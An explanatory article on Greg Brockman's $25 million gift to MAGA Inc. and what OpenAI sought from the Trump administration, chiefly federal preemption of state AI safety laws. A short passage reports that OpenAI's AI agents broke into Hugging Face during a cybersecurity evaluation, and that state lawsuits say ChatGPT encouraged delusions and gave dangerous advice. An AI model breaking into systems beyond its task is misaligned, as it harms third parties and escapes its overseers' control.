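# What OpenAI wanted from the Trump administration when Greg Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.

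## The donation, and what OpenAI was asking of Washington in September 2025

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In September 2025 its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Donald Trump. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The Brockmans had never given nearly this much before. Greg Brockman's largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

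At the time, OpenAI wanted the federal government to provide relief from state AI laws, support its data centers, buy its products and keep federal rules light for its most advanced models. It also had a stake in how closely federal consumer-protection officials scrutinized ChatGPT. A favorable decision after the donation does little by itself to prove that the money influenced it, because Trump had hosted the launch of OpenAI's largest data-center program at the White House almost eight months before the Brockmans gave him anything.

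### What MAGA Inc. reported

MAGA Inc. must disclose its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The money arrived on 12 September 2025, according to SFGate's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift* (2026), which took the date from the super PAC's filing. The Independent reports that Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million that day. Particle's *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*, a summary of an NBC News review of FEC records, gives the same split.

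The filing covers 1 July to 22 December 2025, when MAGA Inc. raised about $102 million. The Brockmans gave nearly a quarter of that, by CNN's calculation in a story carried by the television station KEYT. Foris DAX, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, gave $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov gave $11 million. Together they gave $56 million, or 55% of the total, consistent with the "more than half" in Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Singh's Reuters story, *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*, put the share at "nearly half", though the amounts it lists add up to more. Gifts of $5 million came from the nursing-home owner Ben Landa in August, the venture capitalist Asha Jadeja in the fall, and Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone,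 in December. Fox News counted 25 gifts of $1 million or more in the half-year.

Most outlets call the Brockmans' gift the largest of the period, which is true if the couple counts as one donor. Individually, each spouse gave less than Foris DAX. Over the longer period since the 2024 election, the couple ranks second or tied for second. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) lists Foris DAX first, at $30 million, and reports that the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, gave a combined $25 million.

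Some pages overstate the Brockmans' donation to MAGA Inc. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home*, a Fortune article about a bald eagle, wrote that Greg and Anna each gave $25 million, and credited the Brennan Center. The Brennan Center wrote that the two "together" gave $25 million. CNN's arithmetic also rules out the larger figure, since $50 million would be almost half of what MAGA Inc. raised in the period. The mistake may come from the $50 million that NOTUS reported the couple gave that fall. Half of that went to MAGA Inc. and the rest to Leading the Future, an AI-industry super PAC that opposes state AI laws.

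Published totals for MAGA Inc. differ mainly because they measure different things. According to the news site Catenaa, the filing stops on 22 December because MAGA Inc. had spent $1.7 million on a special House election in Tennessee and owed the FEC a report on that race. The super PAC had $294 million in the bank that day, which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* wrongly gives as the year-end balance. CNN's story gives $294 million in the version published by News Channel Nebraska, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, and $304 million in the version on KEYT. The $304 million figure matches MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), which gives the balance on 1 January 2026 as $304,395,525.76. For the first half of 2025, MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2025) reports $176.9 million raised.

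| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $177 million | Raised, January to June 2025 | MAGA Inc. |
| $102 million | Raised, 1 July to 22 December 2025 | KEYT |
| $289 million | Raised in all of 2025 | NOTUS |
| $305 million | Raised since the 2024 election | Brennan Center |
| $294 million | Cash held on 22 December 2025 | Catenaa |
| $304 million | Cash held on 1 January 2026 | MAGA Inc. |

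The first two rows add up to $279 million, which leaves about $10 million for the last nine days of December. That is consistent with the cash balance, which rose by about $10 million over the same days.

The Brockmans gave in September, but the press didn't find the gift until January, so for more than three months the public could not connect any federal decision with the money. People around Trump were better placed to know about it. The Brennan Center notes that Meredith O'Rourke, the finance director of his 2024 campaign, reportedly tells him who has donated to his causes.

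### A legal gift and a bribe

Super PACs grew out of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations spend on elections independently of candidates. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the limits on contributions to groups that only spend independently. A donor can still give a federal candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, but individuals, corporations and labor unions can give a super PAC any amount.

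MAGA Inc. is still unusual, because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term and he has no campaign left for it to support. NOTUS suggested that the new donors' money could help Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections and also endear the donors to Trump. For a long time MAGA Inc. did little to help Republicans in the midterms. It spent $12.5 million in the first seven months of 2026 and ended July with $403 million in cash. NOTUS's *Trump’s Super PAC Drops $10 Million in Texas Senate Race* reported that the super PAC put $10 million into that race in September, its first major campaign within 60 days of the midterms. Trump said that week that it had "close to" $1 billion, more than double what it had last disclosed. A reserve this large is probably useful to a president even if it is unspent, since candidates in his party may hope for a share of it.

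US bribery law forbids a quid pro quo, an exchange of a gift for a specific official act. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), a case about a state legislator, the Supreme Court ruled that an official who takes a campaign contribution commits extortion only if he takes it in return for an explicit promise to act or not to act. In *Citizens United*, the court added that ingratiation and access are not corruption. So a donor may lawfully give $25 million because he hopes officials will like him and take his calls, or because he already agrees with the president's policies, but not in exchange for a decision. Outsiders may not be able to tell lawful donations from unlawful ones, because they see only a payment and, some time later, a policy.

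Access means the chance to meet officials and be heard, which is different from getting the decision one wants. In Trump's second term it has had something close to a list price. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least four "candlelight dinners" for MAGA Inc. at $1 million a plate between the inauguration and July 2025. Its *MEMO* also listed a "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million a plate. Trump hosted and attended the dinners at his own properties. But Jadeja told NOTUS that her $5 million donation brought no special privileges "except sincere thank you".

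Some donors to MAGA Inc. did get something for themselves. Landa became ambassador to Hungary, and Jared Isaacman, who gave $2 million, became head of NASA. The Brennan Center's most pointed example is Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. Trump pardoned him weeks after Walczak's mother gave $1 million, and his pardon application mentioned her political donations. Even that sequence is not an explicit promise, but the link between donation and benefit is much closer than a company can expect from national AI policy, where the benefit spreads across a whole industry and many other people are pushing for the same result.

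Other AI figures also gave to MAGA Inc. Schouten reported in *Trump's super PAC in powerful financial position with nearly $200 million* that, in the first half of 2025, Elon Musk, who owned the rival AI company xAI, gave $5 million and the investor Marc Andreessen gave $3 million. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, gave $1 million in December 2024. The Brennan Center also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among the AI interests that gave to the super PAC and the inauguration fund. An NBC News analysis, relayed by Market Realist, found a dozen donors who gave MAGA Inc. at least $1 million and had never given as much to any other federal cause. The AI donors' interests sometimes conflicted. Musk was suing OpenAI while he and Brockman were both giving to MAGA Inc., so Trump could not please every AI donor on every question.

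### Brockman's job and his meetings with Trump

In the fall of 2025, Brockman worked in the part of OpenAI most exposed to government. After a sabbatical from August to November 2024, he returned to run a new group called Scaling, which secures the computing power that OpenAI's models need. A year later, *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) described him as leading the whole data-center expansion. The head of Stargate, the program of very large data centers that OpenAI shares with Oracle and SoftBank, reported to him. In early October, he and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, announced a deal for about six gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly three times the output of the Hoover Dam.

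OpenAI had by then committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts, while its revenue was reportedly around $13 billion a year. To fill that gap, it depended on lenders, electric utilities and permits, all of which the federal government can affect. Goldman wrote that many people saw Brockman's political activity as part of an effort to ease the way for Stargate. That is their impression of his motives, but OpenAI did have a large interest in easing Stargate's way.

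Brockman's contacts with Trump began before the gift. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government, lists him in its profile *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026) among those invited to the White House on 21 January 2025, when Trump presented Stargate. In early September, about a week before MAGA Inc. received the $25 million, Brockman and Altman joined other technology executives at a White House dinner, where Brockman praised Trump's "optimism" about AI.

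In October Brockman went to a White House dinner to raise money for Trump's planned ballroom. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that he attended "in his personal capacity" and had not donated to the ballroom. He was also with Trump in Tokyo. The Revolving Door Project dates that trip to November, but Trump was in Tokyo in the last days of October, and Goldman's article of 5 November already mentions the trip. In November both Brockmans attended the state dinner for the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, where The Information reported that they posed for photographs with Musk, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

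The invitations seem to have come faster after September, and they now included Anna Brockman. But an executive in charge of one of the largest construction programs in the country would probably have received some of them anyway. OpenAI already had access in January, when neither Brockman had given anything to Trump's super PAC. At most, the timing suggests that the gift may have made an existing relationship warmer. Brockman may also have decided on the gift, or promised it, before the September dinner, because the filing shows only when the money came in.

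### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI made its fullest statement of what it wanted six months before the gift. Early in 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited the public to suggest priorities for a federal AI Action Plan, and OpenAI (2025) announced its reply on 13 March. Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the 15-page document, which groups the requests under five headings: state law, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI.

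On state law:

- Congress and the administration should protect AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, if those companies join a voluntary federal partnership.
- The Commerce Department should run that partnership, test models through it and share classified intelligence about threats.
- Companies that take part should get an easier path to government contracts.

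On exports:

- The government should keep the Biden administration's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers for access to American AI chips, but put more countries in the top tier.
- It should end the caps on how much computing power each country may buy.
- It should coordinate bans abroad on Chinese AI equipment, including Huawei's chips.

On copyright:

- The government should preserve AI developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works, and should weigh in on lawsuits that threaten it.
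- It should try to stop other countries from imposing stricter copyright rules on American companies.

On infrastructure:

- The government should help finance data centers through a sovereign wealth fund, loans, tax credits, guarantees and advance purchases of computing power.
- Congress should pass a "National Transmission Highway Act" to speed up power lines, fiber-optic cable and gas pipelines.
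- Federal, state and local governments should create "AI Economic Zones" with faster permits and, possibly, exemptions from environmental review.
- The president should use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put some orders ahead of others, to get turbines and transformers to data centers sooner.
- The United States and its allies should form a compact that eases access to capital and supplies for AI infrastructure.
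- The government should digitize its paper records so that AI developers can use them.
- Tax-favored education savings plans should cover training for electricians, construction workers and AI researchers.
- AI companies should have to supply computing power to public universities.

On the government's own use of AI:

- Agencies should shorten the security approval for cloud software, known as FedRAMP, which took 12 to 18 months.
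- They should be free to test AI tools on real data before that approval comes through.
- They should buy directly from AI companies by faster routes.
- The government should pay for custom models that developers train on classified data for national security work.
- It should speed up the clearances that companies need before they can handle classified projects.

Not all of these requests were self-serving. The one about universities would have imposed a cost on AI companies, and Lehane said that OpenAI supported financing ideas the administration had "already proposed". OpenAI's submission was also one of 8,755 comments the White House received on the plan, according to the law firm Mintz (2025), which lists copyright and the displacement of state AI laws among the policies at issue in them. The submission contains no request about consumer-protection inquiries, so evidence of OpenAI's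 interest in them has to come from other documents.

OpenAI sent its requests to one White House office, but some of them needed Congress. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would "require an act of Congress". New tax credits and a transmission act would also need Congress. The executive branch could do much more on its own about software approvals, clearances, purchasing and which orders factories fill first. A gift to the president's super PAC is most likely to matter in those decisions, because they don't need legislators' agreement.

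The administration has much less control over copyright. Courts will largely decide whether training an AI model on copyrighted books and articles is "fair use", meaning use that needs no permission, in suits that publishers and authors have brought against OpenAI and its competitors. The administration can file a brief and Congress can change the statute, but federal judges hold office for life and don't need MAGA Inc.'s support to keep their jobs.

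In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a revised version of the three-tier export rule. In May the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule altogether. That decision was the executive branch's to make, and it suited chipmakers and several foreign governments. The Brockmans gave the $25 million four months later, after the Action Plan had also come out in July, so whatever OpenAI won or lost in either came before the gift.

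### Four questions

The gift may have had a different effect on each of OpenAI's interests, or none. Four questions help to tell.

1. What did OpenAI ask for, and where? A request in a signed submission, a letter or testimony is firmer evidence than a guess about what an AI company must want.
2. Who had the power to grant it? If the answer is Congress, a court or a state legislature, a gift to Trump's super PAC could work only indirectly, through his influence on other people.
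3. What happened before and after 12 September 2025? A policy that was already moving in OpenAI's direction needs no gift to explain it, while a reversal soon afterwards would deserve a closer look.
4. What else explains the result? Trump's advisers had views of their own, competitors lobbied for many of the same things, and OpenAI had ordinary lobbyists. The Revolving Door Project puts the company's federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025 at $5.01 million, about a fifth of what the Brockmans gave MAGA Inc. on a single day.

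## Blocking state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, ninety days after MAGA Inc. received the Brockmans' $25 million, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. OpenAI had asked in March for protection from some of those laws. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It binds them but is not a statute, so Trump could sign it without a vote in Congress. This order looks more like something a donor might have bought than any other decision that followed the gift.

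### What California, New York and Illinois require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, 17 days after the gift. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold OpenAI far exceeds.

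A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds and how it protects unreleased models from theft. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control.

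With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it.

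The company writes its own framework, but California can fine the company for breaking it. The fines are probably the strongest part of the law, which gives officials no power to license a model or stop its release. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

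New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill but ended up close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its opening claim that New York is "leading the world" in AI innovation also matches a sentence about California in SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

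New York's law is still stricter than California's in places. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must describe their safety practices "in detail". A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

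Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is trivial for OpenAI, which takes in that much about every 40 minutes at $13 billion a year. The Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. would have paid 25 such fines. The paperwork and audits cost more, and they create a public record of promises that regulators and plaintiffs can quote. Even so, escaping SB 53 alone hardly seems worth $25 million. The larger worry for an AI company is the state laws that could follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025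 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### How OpenAI came to accept some state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI wanted companies that joined a voluntary federal partnership to be exempt from state rules on frontier-model security. In an August letter to Newsom, Lehane proposed that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

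SB 53 gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then follow the federal version instead. This option covers only incident reports, so a company cannot use it to replace the published framework with a voluntary agreement. Signing the European code has no effect under it either. After Newsom signed the law, an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a path toward "harmonization" with the federal government.

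OpenAI took a similar position on New York in December. Lehane still preferred a single national standard from Congress, but he called New York's decision to join California a step in the right direction. OpenAI had changed its approach. If large states copy one another, a company can build one compliance program for all of them, and Congress can later turn the shared rules into federal law. OpenAI would then get much of the uniformity it wanted without first having to block state laws.

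The shift began before the gift, and it made a federal effort to block state laws somewhat less useful to OpenAI. Such an effort was still of some use because states that copy each other's laws can also add requirements, as Illinois did with its audits.

### What broader protection could be worth

Lawsuits show the money at stake better than the safety statutes do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for younger users and wants to work with states on rules for the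 whole industry.

California sued on 16 November over a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the platform during a cybersecurity evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported that California calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A federal law that shielded AI developers from every kind of state claim could therefore be worth far more to OpenAI than relief from a $1 million fine, but no such law was close to passing. The attorneys general who sued in October are mostly making an old kind of claim, that a company misled its customers, and the main bill in Congress in 2026 would not block state laws that apply to every business. OpenAI had not asked for such a broad shield in March 2025 either, when its request concerned the security of frontier models.

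### Congress refuses twice in 2025

Republicans in Congress were trying to stop state AI laws well before the Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a measure with a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

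The Senate removed the provision on 1 July in a separate vote of 99 to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared for her state's protections for musicians and children, had discussed a compromise but then led the effort to remove it.

Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, examine whether state AI rules interfered with its work. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. At the plan's launch, Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. The Brockmans' money reached MAGA Inc. seven weeks later.

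Republican leaders tried again in November, circulating language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump publicly asked for a federal standard, and a draft executive order also circulated that month. In early December the leaders left the language out of the defense bill, and Trump signed the order within days.

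If the gift was supposed to get Trump to push preemption of state AI laws through Congress, it did not work. He publicly asked for preemption and his party controlled both chambers, but Congress did not pass it.

### What the December order told agencies to do

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), begins with a complaint about 50 different regulatory regimes. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and, until Congress passes one, for action against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. It does not mention SB 53 and singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force AI models to produce false results.

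The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason.

**The Commerce list.** The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and identify laws to refer to the task force. The list had to include any law that makes AI models alter truthful outputs, or that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure criterion could cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both require companies to publish information, but only if those requirements are unconstitutional.

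In the same 90 days, the Commerce Department had to issue a notice about the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment program, a roughly $42 billion fund for extending internet service. States with laws on the list would lose access to "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks. Other agencies had to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law might keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money.

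The FCC had 90 days from the release of the Commerce list to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, had 90 days from the order itself to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban overrides a state law requiring AI models to change truthful outputs.

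**The request for legislation.** Sacks and Trump's science adviser had to draft a proposal for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. They could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most matters concerning data centers, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit only the proposal to Congress, so the task force may still challenge a state's child-safety law.

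### Why state laws stayed in force

Trump could not repeal any state law by signing the order. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute, treaty or congressionally authorized agency regulation overrides conflicting state law, but a president's instruction to his own staff does not. Trump in effect acknowledged this in the order by asking for legislation, and he directed agencies to act only "consistent with applicable law".

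Each threat therefore depends on a judge or on powers granted by Congress. The task force has to persuade a judge, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened its argument about interstate commerce. In that case, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of some pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The Commerce Department can withhold broadband money only as the program's statute allows. The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models, which are not telephone or broadcast services.

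Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, raised the basic objection within days, writing that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The threat of a lawsuit and a smaller grant may still lead a governor to veto a bill, even if the state would probably win in court.

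### What each part had produced a year later

| Part of the order | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | 10 January 2026 | The department sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the law before a court ruled |
| Commerce list of state laws | 11 March 2026 | None in Broadband Breakfast's review of the year |
| Broadband notice | 11 March 2026 | None in the same review |
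| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the Commerce list | None in the same review |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | A proposed statement, which the FTC put out for comment on 1 July |
| Proposal for legislation | None | A framework on 20 March, but no statute |

In a 29 November review of the year, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to block state AI laws as the order itself, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement. It mentioned no Commerce list, broadband notice or FCC proceeding. Any that exist have had little visible effect. The Commerce list matters most, because the broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on it and the FCC's deadline runs from its publication.

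The administration got its best result in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act put duties on companies that make or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. In EPIC's view, the new law removed many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already delayed it once. xAI is a rival of OpenAI, and OpenAI's request was about frontier-model safety, which was not the subject of Colorado's law.

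Nearly four months after the deadline, the FTC's two commissioners voted to seek comment on their policy statement. They argue that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Courts recognize implied preemption, under which a federal law can displace a state law without expressly mentioning it. But courts decide whether there is a conflict, and a policy statement mostly gives them the agency's view. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

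Informal pressure may have worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. It died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House on AI did not end his political career, even in a heavily Republican state.

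ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked him to veto it, and Illinois passed SB 315. In December 2026, all three states with frontier-safety laws still had them, and New York's was weeks from taking effect.

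### What Congress did in 2026

The White House sent its legislative framework to Congress on 20 March, again asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed it, while EPIC called it "light on protection". By September, members of both parties had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Two efforts to pair preemption with new federal rules matter most for OpenAI.

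In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have had to disclose information about their models, undergo a form of outside audit and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The draft ran to 269 pages, and House Democrats' own commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

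The White House was meanwhile negotiating a different trade in the Senate. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, relays an Axios report that it would support three online-safety measures in exchange for three years without state AI regulation:

- the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms take more care to protect minors
- the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness
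- a federal requirement for age verification.

Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium a year earlier, was finishing the text. Free-speech groups objected. The offer shows that the administration's position was weak. Even after the order, it had to offer senators policies they wanted in exchange for their votes, and those policies could impose new duties on technology companies, possibly including OpenAI.

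Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California and New York use. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about risk, third-party audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their protections for minors, their rules for companies that use AI and their control over their own purchases.

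This bill resembles OpenAI's later position in that it has a federal version of the state safety laws and one set of rules for the largest developers. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsored it, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, which is the last action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

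The November midterms then changed the bargaining. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) reports that Democrats are set to control both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is possible. On 19 November Trahan announced that she would rewrite the bill for "floor preemption", in which federal law displaces weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in force.

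A federal floor would give OpenAI a uniform minimum, but the company would still have to watch every state legislature. If Congress set a 15-day deadline for incident reports, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Illinois could keep its annual audit requirement even if Congress did not require audits. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

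### Leading the Future

At about the same time, the Brockmans helped fund Leading the Future, a more direct campaign against state AI laws. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its other main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Brockmans later cancelled a second gift. Republican strategist Zac Moffatt and Democratic strategist Josh Vlasto run the group, which supports candidates of both parties through separate affiliates.

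Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Attacking him could also warn legislators elsewhere that they might lose their next race over an AI safety bill. A sister organization, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI framework in November 2025, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Bores, fought similar opposition in Albany. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* accuses technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending "millions" to kill or weaken the bill.

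The Brockmans' support for Leading the Future makes their views on state AI laws fairly clear, but it also weakens the case that those laws were the main purpose of the MAGA Inc. gift. That super PAC was already devoted to this one issue and could pressure members of Congress, who alone could grant full preemption. MAGA Inc. offered the president's goodwill instead, which was useful for many other things OpenAI needed.

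### Did the gift buy the order?

The timing and mechanism both fit a link between the donation and the order. Trump controlled the order, the Brockmans had just become two of his largest donors, and they attended a White House state dinner with Sacks in November. Almost every part of the order gives Sacks a role, from choosing lawsuits to drafting legislation. Republicans were also divided over preemption, which Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida and several senators opposed. Trump had to choose between parts of his own coalition, and donations may have more influence on a choice like that.

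But Trump had already called for a single federal standard in July, and much of the order develops ideas circulating by then. The clause on discretionary grants and the FCC proceeding both draw on the Action Plan, and the broadband condition resembles Cruz's version of the moratorium. Dentons' *Executive Order Establishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* says the order builds on the July plan. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) places it in a series of actions that began in January 2025, when Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

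The task force, the Commerce list and the FTC statement are harder to trace to the plan, so they are the parts to examine for signs that the donation bought something. But none of them is specific to OpenAI. The task force helps any company that dislikes a state law, and the law it went after was the one xAI was fighting. The order omits OpenAI's March proposal, an exemption for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership. Trump also wrote that the national framework should ensure that "copyrights are respected", which is awkward for OpenAI because it is defending itself against publishers.

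Many others wanted the same result. Andreessen had given to MAGA Inc. before the Brockmans did, and he was also funding Leading the Future. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The figure depends on CCIA's assumptions, but it gave officials an argument for the order unrelated to campaign money. If the Brockmans had given nothing, Trump would still have had a published policy, industry allies and a defeat in Congress to respond to.

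The order's poor results do not show what anyone intended, since a donor in September could not know that SB 53 would still be in force a year later. Better evidence would be a message tying the money to the order, a draft from OpenAI that reappears in its text, or a change in Trump's position after 12 September, but none of these has become public. The AI industry's donations as a whole may have made Trump more willing to override the Republicans who objected, and the Brockmans' share of that money was large. The evidence does not support the much stronger claim that their $25 million bought the order.

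## Federal help for data centers

Data centers were a much larger expense for OpenAI than state AI laws. The company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to computing capacity, more than a century of revenue at the rate reported in late 2025. The plan made sense only if revenue grew enormously and lenders, landlords and suppliers paid for most of the construction in the meantime.

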